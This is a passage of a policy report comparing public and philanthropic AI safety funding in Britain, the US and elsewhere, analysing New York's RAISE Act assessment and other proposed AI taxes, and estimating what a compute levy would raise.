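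AISI's £240 million over four years is 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget. The Met Office, the national weather service, gets £327 million in 2026/27 alone. Britain also spends far more on building up its AI industry than on testing AI. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is almost 27 times AISI's average planned budget for a year.

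Even so, £60 million supports a substantial organization. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026).

The £27 million for the Alignment Project should not simply be added to AISI's budget, because it comes from several funders and any share that AISI pays from its own budget would be counted twice. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the project a "funding consortium". Besides OpenAI and Microsoft, its supporters include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funds, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The UK government announcement does not give their individual contributions. The grants, of up to £1 million each, went to projects in eight countries, so the £27 million also doesn't measure what Britain spends on its own researchers.

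AISI also runs smaller programs. Its Challenge Fund offers £5 million for AI security research, with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. At the maximum grant, this would pay for 25 projects.

Another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds ambitious research that may fail. It has committed £59 million to a program on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets stated requirements. Tests of software for an electricity grid might try a million situations and find no dangerous overload, but a formal proof would cover every situation that the mathematical model allows. The proof would only be as good as that model. ARIA is building open-source tools that AI agents could use to write software together with such proofs.

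ARIA originally planned for the program to develop specialized AI systems that used the tools, and to show that these systems could work safely in fields such as energy and supply chains. It hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. But frontier models advanced faster than ARIA expected, and it concluded that potentially dangerous AI would become openly available anyway. By May 2026 it was concentrating on the tools and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

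ARIA opened a second program, Scaling Trust, in 2026. It offers nearly £50 million for research on how AI agents can deal with one another securely, for example when negotiating or paying on behalf of their users. *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. Together, the two ARIA programs exceed AISI's budget for one year, but ARIA will spend the money over several years.

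### The United States

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Congress gave NIST $1.847 billion for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST could therefore comply while giving CAISI less than $10 million.

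Some accounts do not make this distinction clear. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, describes the larger sum as "up to $55 million". The exact wording is in an explanatory statement that accompanied the spending law. Under a provision printed in the Congressional Record (2026), this statement has the same effect on how agencies allocate funds as the joint statement that House and Senate negotiators normally write. Agencies generally follow these directions, even though the amounts are not in the law.

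The $55 million covers NIST's AI research in general, not just safety, and the agency's AI interests extend well beyond testing frontier models. For example, NIST plans to put up to $70 million of its own money over five years into an institute for AI in manufacturing. But counting only CAISI's $10 million would leave out any useful research on reliability elsewhere in NIST.

Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set up CAISI in 2024 but cut the agency's overall budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. The cut created major operational difficulties, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). For 2026, Congress raised NIST's total budget by 59%, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but kept CAISI's maximum at $10 million. Part of NIST's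 increase was for local projects that members of Congress had requested, so the agency could not spend all of it on its own priorities.

CAISI also received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. GSA announced the money in July 2024 for evaluation tools, model testing, guidance and technical research (*Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes it as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the $10 million to the 2026 appropriation gives CAISI about $15 million for that year.

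Representative Haley Stevens, by contrast, called the money a "one-time grant". She and Representative Jay Obernolte had asked for another $10 million in regular appropriations, but Congress didn't provide it. Whether it was a loan or a grant, the money was temporary, and CAISI could not use it to promise staff permanent jobs.

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overhead. CAISI's $15 million would therefore pay for about 43 such employees if it spent nothing on computing power or outside contractors. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic tests and give officials a clearer view of the main risks. Doing everything the Trump administration asked of it in the 2025 AI Action Plan would cost $84 million, including $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following AI developments.

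The $84 million is close to AISI's planned budget of £60 million (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound). IFP used staffing at AISI and similar organizations to check its own estimates, so the similarity is not independent evidence that $80 million is the right amount. IFP is more convincing when it argues that CAISI cannot afford to do all that the administration asks of it. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including universities and a software industry association, asked congressional appropriators to increase funding for NIST's AI work.

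IFP thinks NIST could also find money in its own budget. Its main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP considers about 70% of that flexible. But according to Federal Budget IQ, Congress capped CAISI's share of the 2026 AI money and restricted agencies' ability to move funds. NIST might therefore need the appropriations committees' approval for a large transfer.

### Why published comparisons differ

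British spending on AISI is "almost six times" US spending on CAISI according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and about eight times according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The two ratios differ mainly because of the loan. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI, and the Associated Press counts $10 million.

The ratio also depends on which British year is used. At the same exchange rate, AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 is about $88 million, and its £60 million for 2026/27 is about $80 million. Dividing $88 million by $15 million gives 5.9, and dividing $80 million by $10 million gives 8. These results match the published ratios, though neither article states which British amount it used. The other two combinations give 5.3 and 8.8.

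The lower ratios are better for comparing what the two centers could spend in 2026, and the higher ones for comparing regular funding, because the US loan was temporary. None of these figures includes the increase for AISI that Britain announced in October 2026.

The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in money. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many employees as CAISI, so it has up to twice as much money per employee. Its salaries are not necessarily twice as high, because its budget can also cover computing power, outside contracts and research grants.

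The US testing budget looks even smaller as a share of total government spending. The UK government spends roughly £1.3 trillion a year, of which AISI receives £66 million. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion, so the same share would be about $355 million, more than 20 times CAISI's funding in 2026. IFP puts the equivalent US figure at $850 million a year, which seems too high, though IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending.

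The effect of the additional British money is harder to judge. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. AISI's larger budget is a plausible reason. But in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, a restriction that more money would not have removed, so some of CAISI's findings may have remained private.

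### Research grants in the United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, ran a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It supported research on AI systems that remain safe in extreme situations and on ways to detect unusual or unsafe behavior. The program initially offered $20 million, partly from private donors, according to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, equal to about 0.1% of its $8.75 billion budget for 2026. It has since archived the funding opportunity.

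NSF funds much more AI research outside this program. It has announced $100 million for national AI research institutes, which also work on education and on using AI in other sciences. Some of that research may help make AI safer, but counting all $100 million as safety spending would be misleading.

The defense research agency DARPA has a similar problem of definition. Its CLARA program combines machine learning, which works on many tasks but makes errors that are hard to explain, with automated reasoning, which follows explicit logical rules. DARPA (2026) notes that automated reasoning makes results easier to verify but works on a narrower range of problems. A combined system might learn to recognize a situation from data and then decide what to do using rules that people can check. Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants, reports awards of up to $2 million per team and a requirement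 to release the software as open source, which makes it easier for civilian researchers to use the results.

SABER, another DARPA program, is more specifically military. The agency gave the defense company BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop ways of finding cyber vulnerabilities in AI systems used on the battlefield, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. Methods for detecting it could help protect civilian models too, but the contract doesn't pay anyone to test whether a frontier model might escape human control.

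DARPA's AI Forward initiative shows how much the definition of safety affects spending totals. Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026* reports that the government's 2025 budget request included $310 million for the initiative, whose theme is trustworthiness. Counting all of it would make US safety spending look several times larger than Britain's. But "trustworthy" here often means that a weapon or other military system works reliably in difficult conditions. The $310 million is also the amount requested, not the amount spent.

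AI Forge, a joint DARPA and NSF program, is closer to what AI safety researchers usually mean by safety research. The agencies planned to support university work on understanding how models reach their answers, controlling models and protecting them from attack. Granted AI reported expected grants of about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year, CAISI involvement, and a planned start in summer 2026.

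### Other governments

In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, reported in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* that the United States had announced less money for its AI safety institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had for theirs. The center conceded that annual figures would move the US to the middle of the group at best, but argued that the US should spend more than the others because it invests far more in AI.

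In 2024, Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute. This averages C$10 million a year, which is less than CAISI's appropriation of US$10 million. Australia committed A$29.9 million to its own institute in its 2025 National AI Plan.

In 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The government had already put S$50 million into the center for research on trust in digital technology generally, including ways to share data without revealing personal information, so only part of that money was for AI safety.

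India's budget separates safety from other AI spending. In 2024, the government approved about ₹104 billion over five years for its IndiaAI Mission, including about ₹205 million (0.2%) for a part called Safe and Trusted AI. Most of the rest is for computing power, startups, developing Indian AI models, and skills training.

The European Union's AI Office is harder to compare with AISI or CAISI because it is also a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so its staff include lawyers and policy specialists as well as people who can test models. Comparing total budgets would therefore conflate the AI Office's enforcement work with AISI's voluntary testing.

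South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute, with plans for at least 30 staff, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Japan's institute is part of a public information technology agency and works with several ministries. China's is a network of existing universities, research centers and government-linked institutes. Counting only the central office's budget would leave out work that other members of these networks pay for, but counting the members' full budgets would include a great deal of unrelated research.

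### Philanthropy and company spending

Private donors have paid for part of some government programs. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, contributed $5 million to NSF's safety program, a quarter of the $20 million the program initially offered.

Philanthropists also make grants directly to researchers, on a scale similar to that of governments. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single 2025 call for technical AI safety research, four times what Congress allowed CAISI for a year. The Alignment Project, which combines money from governments, companies and philanthropists, offered £27 million (about $36 million).

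Public spending has grown. AISI's budget alone is now about $80 million, and CAISI, ARIA, Canada and private foundations add to that. Shulman and Thornley's worldwide estimate of less than $100 million a year is therefore probably out of date, even though some of AISI's budget goes to fraud and other non-catastrophic risks.

Company spending is harder to compare because companies decide for themselves what counts as safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's estimate of the ratio of capability to safety spending gives a rough idea. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a company that spent $10 billion a year on capabilities would spend $100 million on safety, which is more than AISI's entire budget. At 20 to 1, it would spend $500 million.

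Companies probably spend much more on AI safety than governments do, even if safety is a small part of their budgets. But a company's safety spending does not replace the independent testing and shared research that public money can pay for.

### What the budgets leave out

Published figures probably understate spending on national security tests of AI models, because AISI's and CAISI's budgets don't include their partner agencies' costs. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. IFP expects the US energy and homeland security departments to help CAISI develop tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Some of this work is secret. The officials who run such tests may need classified information, and they may work for an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory.

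CAISI's budget can also understate its staffing, because other US agencies can lend it employees while continuing to pay their salaries. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, ten borrowed specialists would add $3.5 million of labor, more than a third of CAISI's appropriation. If another agency pays CAISI to do an evaluation, that spending would appear in the other agency's accounts.

Agencies' names and purposes also change. In February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security", which he said better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). AISI still studies whether AI systems could escape human control, but its total budget doesn't show how much it spends on this. The US government gave CAISI a stronger focus on national security and foreign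 AI in 2025. Some of CAISI's budget now pays for measuring how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, which is useful to officials but does not directly make AI safer.

Governments can also announce the same money more than once. The Technology Modernization Fund's $10 million was announced in 2024, but $5 million of it was also included in CAISI's $15 million budget for 2026, so adding the two figures would count that $5 million twice. Multi-year totals can also mislead. AISI's £240 million covers four years, which averages £60 million a year and is therefore not an increase on the annual figure of £66 million.

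A budget records what a government intends to spend. DSIT warns that its planned figures may not match its year-end accounts, and CAISI could spend $6 million and still be consistent with its stated "up to $10 million". An agency that can't hire enough specialists may leave part of its budget unspent.

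## Laws and bills that charge AI companies

On January 1, 2027, New York will begin charging the largest AI developers for the cost of overseeing them. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes the charge and also requires those developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The charge is a regulatory assessment, not a compute levy. Members of Congress have proposed much broader taxes on AI, but mostly for purposes other than safety.

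### Who pays in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law has two tests for who must pay.

The first test is training compute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes fine-tuning and other material changes after the original training run. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to fine-tune it.

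The second test is revenue. Only a "large frontier developer" pays, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This includes revenue from outside AI and outside New York. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue would qualify if a company with $10 billion in revenue controlled it, but an independent laboratory with $400 million would not, however much compute it used.

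Under New York's frontier AI law, a company that only uses other companies' models owes nothing, even if it is a bank with $100 billion in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains that hosting a model or building an application on one does not make a company a frontier developer. The law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

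This law therefore uses compute as a threshold, not as the base of the charge. The amendments also reduced its role. The original act used compute to decide which developers counted as large, while the amended act uses revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### What the assessment pays for

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate text requires the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the act. DFS can also charge for indirect costs, which would normally include office space and a share of the department's legal and payroll staff.

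The new office inside DFS is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It will register large developers and receive reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must normally file within 72 hours. Every three months it will also receive summaries of any assessments developers have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. From 2028 it must publish an annual report, including any recommended changes to the law.

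DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, joined in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act sets neither a budget for the office nor a maximum for the assessment. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, an office of 20 people would cost $7 million a year. If seven developers shared this equally, each would owe $1 million, or at most 0.2% of its revenue.

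The assessment funds oversight, not safety research. The act does not instruct DIGIT to award research grants or test models itself. New York has set up a separate center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. The center has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT might be able to pay the center for its help and count the payment as an operating expense, but the act does not address this.

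It is also unclear whether developers will pay for lawsuits against violators. The state attorney general, whose office is separate from DFS, is responsible for those lawsuits and announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The assessment covers the cost of "administering the obligations" in the act, which DFS could interpret as only its own work or as including some of the attorney general's.

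### The undecided formula

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose DIGIT cost $10 million a year and oversaw three developers. The table shows three ways to divide that cost among them.

| Developer | Group revenue | Training compute | Equal shares | By revenue | By compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ operations | $3.33 million | $7.5 million | $2 million |
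| B | $90 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | $3.33 million | $2.25 million | $5 million |
| C | $10 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | $3.33 million | $250,000 | $3 million |

Developer C would pay about 13 times as much with equal shares as with shares based on revenue. Revenue is easy to check, since the act already requires it for the $500 million test, but a conglomerate's share would be based on its revenue from phones and advertising as well as AI. DFS could avoid this by counting only AI revenue or only revenue from New York. Each choice would need its own definition, which companies would have a reason to dispute.

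If DFS chose compute, the assessment would become a compute levy. In the example, it would charge $1 million for every 10²⁶ operations. Renting the chips for a training run of that size would cost at least $56 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the levy would add less than 2% to that cost.

New York's insurance assessment has almost the same wording as the RAISE Act's. Section 206 of the state's Financial Services Law also covers operating expenses "including all direct and indirect costs" and divides insurers' share pro rata (Counsel Stack, *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*). But section 206 bases the division on the premiums each insurer collects for risks in New York, while the RAISE Act doesn't specify a basis.

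DFS may therefore settle the formula in a regulation, and the act authorizes DIGIT to write rules as needed. A recent precedent is a 2022 law that told DFS to charge licensed virtual currency businesses for the cost of regulating them, which DFS carried out through a separate regulation, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1*. That law limits the charge to expenses "solely attributable" to regulating those businesses. The RAISE Act lacks that phrase, so developers may have a weaker argument against paying part of DFS's general overhead.

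DFS normally collects such money from banks through four quarterly bills based on its estimated budget and a final bill based on actual spending, according to the state's *Billing and assessment process*. If DFS billed AI developers the same way, estimated DIGIT's costs at $8 million and charged one developer 25% of the total, that developer would pay $500,000 each quarter. If DIGIT actually spent $8.8 million, the developer's final bill would be $200,000.

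When a few companies fund a fixed budget, each company's charge also depends on how many others pay. If seven developers shared $7 million equally and one fell below the revenue threshold, the other six would each owe about $167,000 more.

A developer that refuses to pay faces an unusual mix of penalties. The act forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in New York without "paying the required share", a potentially severe penalty. After a hearing, DIGIT can also levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Davis Wright Tremaine reads this as recovery of the unpaid money, though the wording might also let DIGIT charge that amount on top of the original bill. A missing or false registration carries a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company the rule covers. New York has a registration portal, and large developers must register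 by January 1, but a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the rule against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers.

### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same two tests as New York, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It requires the same safety plans but does not charge developers. New York ties its charge to the registration statement that large developers file, and Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 does not require one. California has its existing Office of Emergency Services receive incident reports, so it had no new regulator to fund. SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

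Early versions of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers fees up to the reasonable cost of its work. Legislators removed the division before they passed the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent safety audits. If a developer hires its own auditor, it pays for safety checks without any money passing through the government. This avoids disputes over taxes and budgets, but as in financial auditing, the auditor depends on the company it examines for future business.

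The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, charges developers of general-purpose models no supervisory fee. The EU budget funds the AI Office. The European Commission can fine these developers for violations, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI, the EU could copy the fee in its Digital Services Act, which very large online platforms and search engines pay each year toward their supervision.

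### Federal frontier AI bills

Three federal proposals from late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, raise the same funding question at a larger scale. Charging developers would free a federal regulator from yearly appropriations only if the law also gave the regulator standing permission to spend the money.

Suppose Congress copied New York's section 1428 word for word and the new regulator collected $80 million from developers. Unless the law also let the regulator keep that money, it would go to the Treasury, and Congress could still appropriate only $10 million for the regulator that year.

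### Proposals to tax AI

Much larger charges have come from people who want to tax AI for other reasons. Ramzanali sorts 34 possible taxes into six groups.

| Group | Number of taxes | Who would pay | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 10 | Operators, owners, investors and cloud providers | Electricity tax, water fee, cloud computing tax |
| Chips | 2 | Data center operators, chip importers and exporters | Computer equipment tax, chip tariff |
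| Data | 3 | AI model makers, platforms and data brokers | Data tax, data broker tax |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business users | Token tax, AI revenue tax, public ownership |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals and heirs | Value-added tax, wealth tax |

None of the 34 headings mentions training compute, AI testing or AI oversight. The taxes closest to a compute levy are those on computer equipment, chips, cloud computing, electricity and tokens. All of these would also apply to a lot of computing unrelated to frontier models.

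The four best-known US proposals fall into two of these groups. Representative Casar's bill would create an excise tax (a tax on the sale of a particular product). The tax would be based on either tokens or revenue, whichever produces the larger amount, and the money would be spent on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. A company that merged every two tokens into one to lower its tax would halve its token count, but it would still owe at least the amount based on its revenue.

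Bridgewater, the investment firm, has also proposed a token tax. Both plans face the problem of defining a token. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would identify a single token. An AI company can easily count its own tokens, but two companies can divide the same sentence into different numbers of them. A tax law would have to either accept each company's count or impose a standard one.

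Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on data centers. Data centers are easier to find than tokens, and companies can't quickly move them abroad. But without exemptions, the tax would also fall on email, video and business software. It would miss AI companies that rent computing power in other countries.

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would charge AI companies a 50% tax, paid in stock instead of cash. According to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, the bill puts into practice an academic proposal to raise revenue and make the public "owners with a voice" inside the largest AI companies. Taking payment in stock would let the government tax companies that have valuable shares but no profits. However, a testing office couldn't pay salaries with stock. It would get money only if the fund sold shares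 or received dividends and Congress directed some of that money to the office.

### How many proposals reserve money for safety

Of the three charges above that specify where the money goes, only New York's reserves it for AI safety, and only to administer the state's own law. Casar's list of uses does not include safety, and Sanders's bill is mainly about public ownership. A public shareholder could push a company to spend more on safety, but it could also push for higher dividends, so public ownership is not a substitute for earmarking money for safety.

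Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that the AI levies under discussion in the United States and Britain were mostly meant to make up for lost jobs. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, lists three broad aims for federal AI taxes: sharing the gains more fairly, addressing specific harms, and giving the public a stake in AI companies. Paying for safety tests could fit under the second aim, but a tax can also address a harm by making the harmful activity more expensive.

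Tax experts naturally focus on job losses, which threaten the government's income. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, as Ramzanali points out, so a shift from wages to profits could greatly reduce revenue. A national testing program costing tens of millions of dollars is too small to matter in that debate. Its supporters could ask for a tiny share of a large AI tax, but they would compete with the jobs programs, housing and other uses that attracted votes for the tax.

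Proposals to earmark money for safety have mainly come from outside legislatures. Faivre and Cen suggest an oversight tax, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would use recovered tax credits for public safety work. Contributors to online forums about AI risk have proposed taxing training data or training runs to fund safety research. A tax on training runs would be a compute levy. A data tax would be based on the amount of material a model learns from, which is harder to define than the amount of compute. The law would need separate rules for cases where a developer might train on the same text four times, remove duplicates beforehand, or have another model generate new text. A count of operations would include the computation in all of these cases.

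### Federal challenges to state laws

The most immediate threat to New York's assessment is federal preemption, in which federal law overrides conflicting state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national approach to AI and created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House told Spangler in September 2026 that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

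An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration would have to persuade a court that the RAISE Act conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new law. Trump's National Policy Framework for AI proposes preempting state laws that regulate AI development, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's laws prime targets. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that also covered taxes and fees aimed specifically at AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

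New York's assessment is vulnerable because it depends on the rest of the act. DFS can charge only for administering the act's obligations, so if a court struck down all of them, DFS would have nothing to charge for. If a court rejected only the assessment, the act's severability clause would keep the other provisions in force. Developers would still have to publish safety plans and report incidents, but New York would have to fund DIGIT from general taxes.

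### When a fee becomes a tax

A fee pays for a service or for the cost of regulating the payer, while a tax raises money for general public purposes and usually faces stricter rules. New York's assessment looks like a fee because it covers only the cost of administering rules for the companies that pay it. A levy on the same companies to fund university research would look more like a tax.

In *Sinclair Paint* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed a charge on companies whose products had contributed to lead contamination, which paid for screening and treating children. The court treated the charge as a regulatory fee, so the legislature had not needed the two-thirds majority that California requires for taxes. In 2010 voters passed Proposition 26, which classifies most such charges as taxes but makes an exception for the reasonable costs of licenses, inspections and audits. The legislature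 could therefore probably charge AI developers for an office like DIGIT with a simple majority, but it would probably need two-thirds to make them pay for safety research.

The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act also forbids states from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A state tax on tokens sold online could face a challenge if similar services sold in other ways went untaxed. The act doesn't count a fee for a specific privilege, service or benefit as a tax, which gives states another reason to prefer a narrow assessment.

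The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that exporters did not have to pay a harbor maintenance charge based on the value of their cargo, because the value was a poor measure of how much they used the ports. An export charge on AI chips, one of the options in Ramzanali's list, would face the same objection if it were a percentage of the price. Spending the money on safety research would not remove this objection, since the exporter would get no service in return.

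The Constitution also requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. Warren and Sanders are senators, so the taxes they propose could become law only through a House bill, though the Senate can amend a tax bill that the House has passed. The Supreme Court has ruled that this requirement does not cover charges that fund a particular government program, so a bill for an AI testing assessment could start in the Senate more easily than one for a general AI tax.

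A 2025 Supreme Court decision reduced the legal risk of letting an agency set the amount companies must pay. The Court upheld the Universal Service Fund, which collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service. It rejected critics' argument that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission too much freedom to decide how much to collect, finding that the law set sufficient limits. A federal AI assessment tied to the cost of specified testing work could be defended on similar grounds.

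### Limits on earmarking

A state can lawfully charge AI companies and still not give the money to a testing office. New York's constitution allows no payment from state funds without an appropriation, so DIGIT can't spend the assessments that DFS collects for it unless the legislature approves. The state budget therefore limits the office's size, even though the assessed companies pay for it. This makes fee funding significantly less independent than it seems, although legislators have little to gain from cutting an office that costs other taxpayers nothing.

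Some governments restrict earmarking more directly. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate tax or license revenue to a special purpose, with a few exceptions. EU budget rules generally pool all revenue to pay for all spending, with exceptions for assigned revenue such as the supervisory fees on online platforms. Fines under the AI Act don't automatically go to the AI Office. In Britain, taxes normally go into a single government account, and the Treasury has long resisted reserving them for particular uses.

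The US Congress could use budget reconciliation to pass a levy and spend its revenue with a simple majority in the Senate, but reconciliation is a poor way to create a regulator. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy purpose, and keeping the provision in the bill then takes 60 votes. A tax on AI chips and a fixed sum for CAISI could survive such an objection. A requirement that developers submit their models for testing probably would not, so Congress could fund a testing program that companies were still free to refuse.

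## Estimates of what a compute levy would raise and do

A levy that paid only for AI testing could be very small. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration asked of it. A 1% levy on large training runs might raise less than that, because there are few such runs. But $84 million is less than 0.2% of one leading developer's likely revenue in 2026.

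### What a 1% levy would raise

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this run costs about $139 million. A 1% levy on it would raise about $1.4 million, so raising $84 million would take about 60 runs of this size in a year.

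The answer depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) lists the maximum speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and assumes that the chip reaches half of that. At that speed the same run would take about 415 million chip-hours, six times as many. The paper uses the chip's rating for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, but developers train models mainly on the chip's specialized circuits, which are more than seven times as fast. A tax office that had to convert FLOP into dollars would need to settle such details in advance.

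Training runs are also getting larger. Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January 2026 that the largest were approaching 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the assumptions above, a run of that size would cost about $1.4 billion, and a 1% levy on six such runs would raise nearly all of the $84 million.

A levy that also covered running models would have a broader base. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for an exchange of 750 tokens. At that rate, the roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI was handling in 2025 would take about 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year. At the same cost per operation, a 1% levy would have raised about $10 million a year from those prompts. Current use is probably much heavier, because AI agents process far more text than a short chat involves. The median run on AISI's simulated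 company network used as many tokens as 97,000 of these exchanges.

Revenue is an even larger base. According to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second quarter, which was up 144% from the first. That implies about $33 billion for the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and a 0.17% charge would raise $84 million from Anthropic alone.

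The next table shows the charge that would raise $84 million from each possible base. The amounts in the middle column are round numbers for illustration, except for Anthropic's revenue. The $30,000 chip price is Bornstein and Bedi's figure for an H100, and the token price is what AISI paid in its test.

| Base | Assumed amount in one year | Charge that raises $84 million |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP | 6% of the computing cost |
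| Training FLOP | Three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP | 2% of the computing cost |
| Chip-hours | 2 million chips running all year | Half a cent per hour (0.24%) |
| Chips bought | 3 million chips at $30,000 | $28 per chip (0.09%) |
| Electricity | 200 billion kilowatt-hours | 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Tokens sold | 10 quadrillion at $2.30 per million | 0.8 cents per million tokens (0.37%) |
| Revenue | Anthropic's, about $50 billion | 0.17% |

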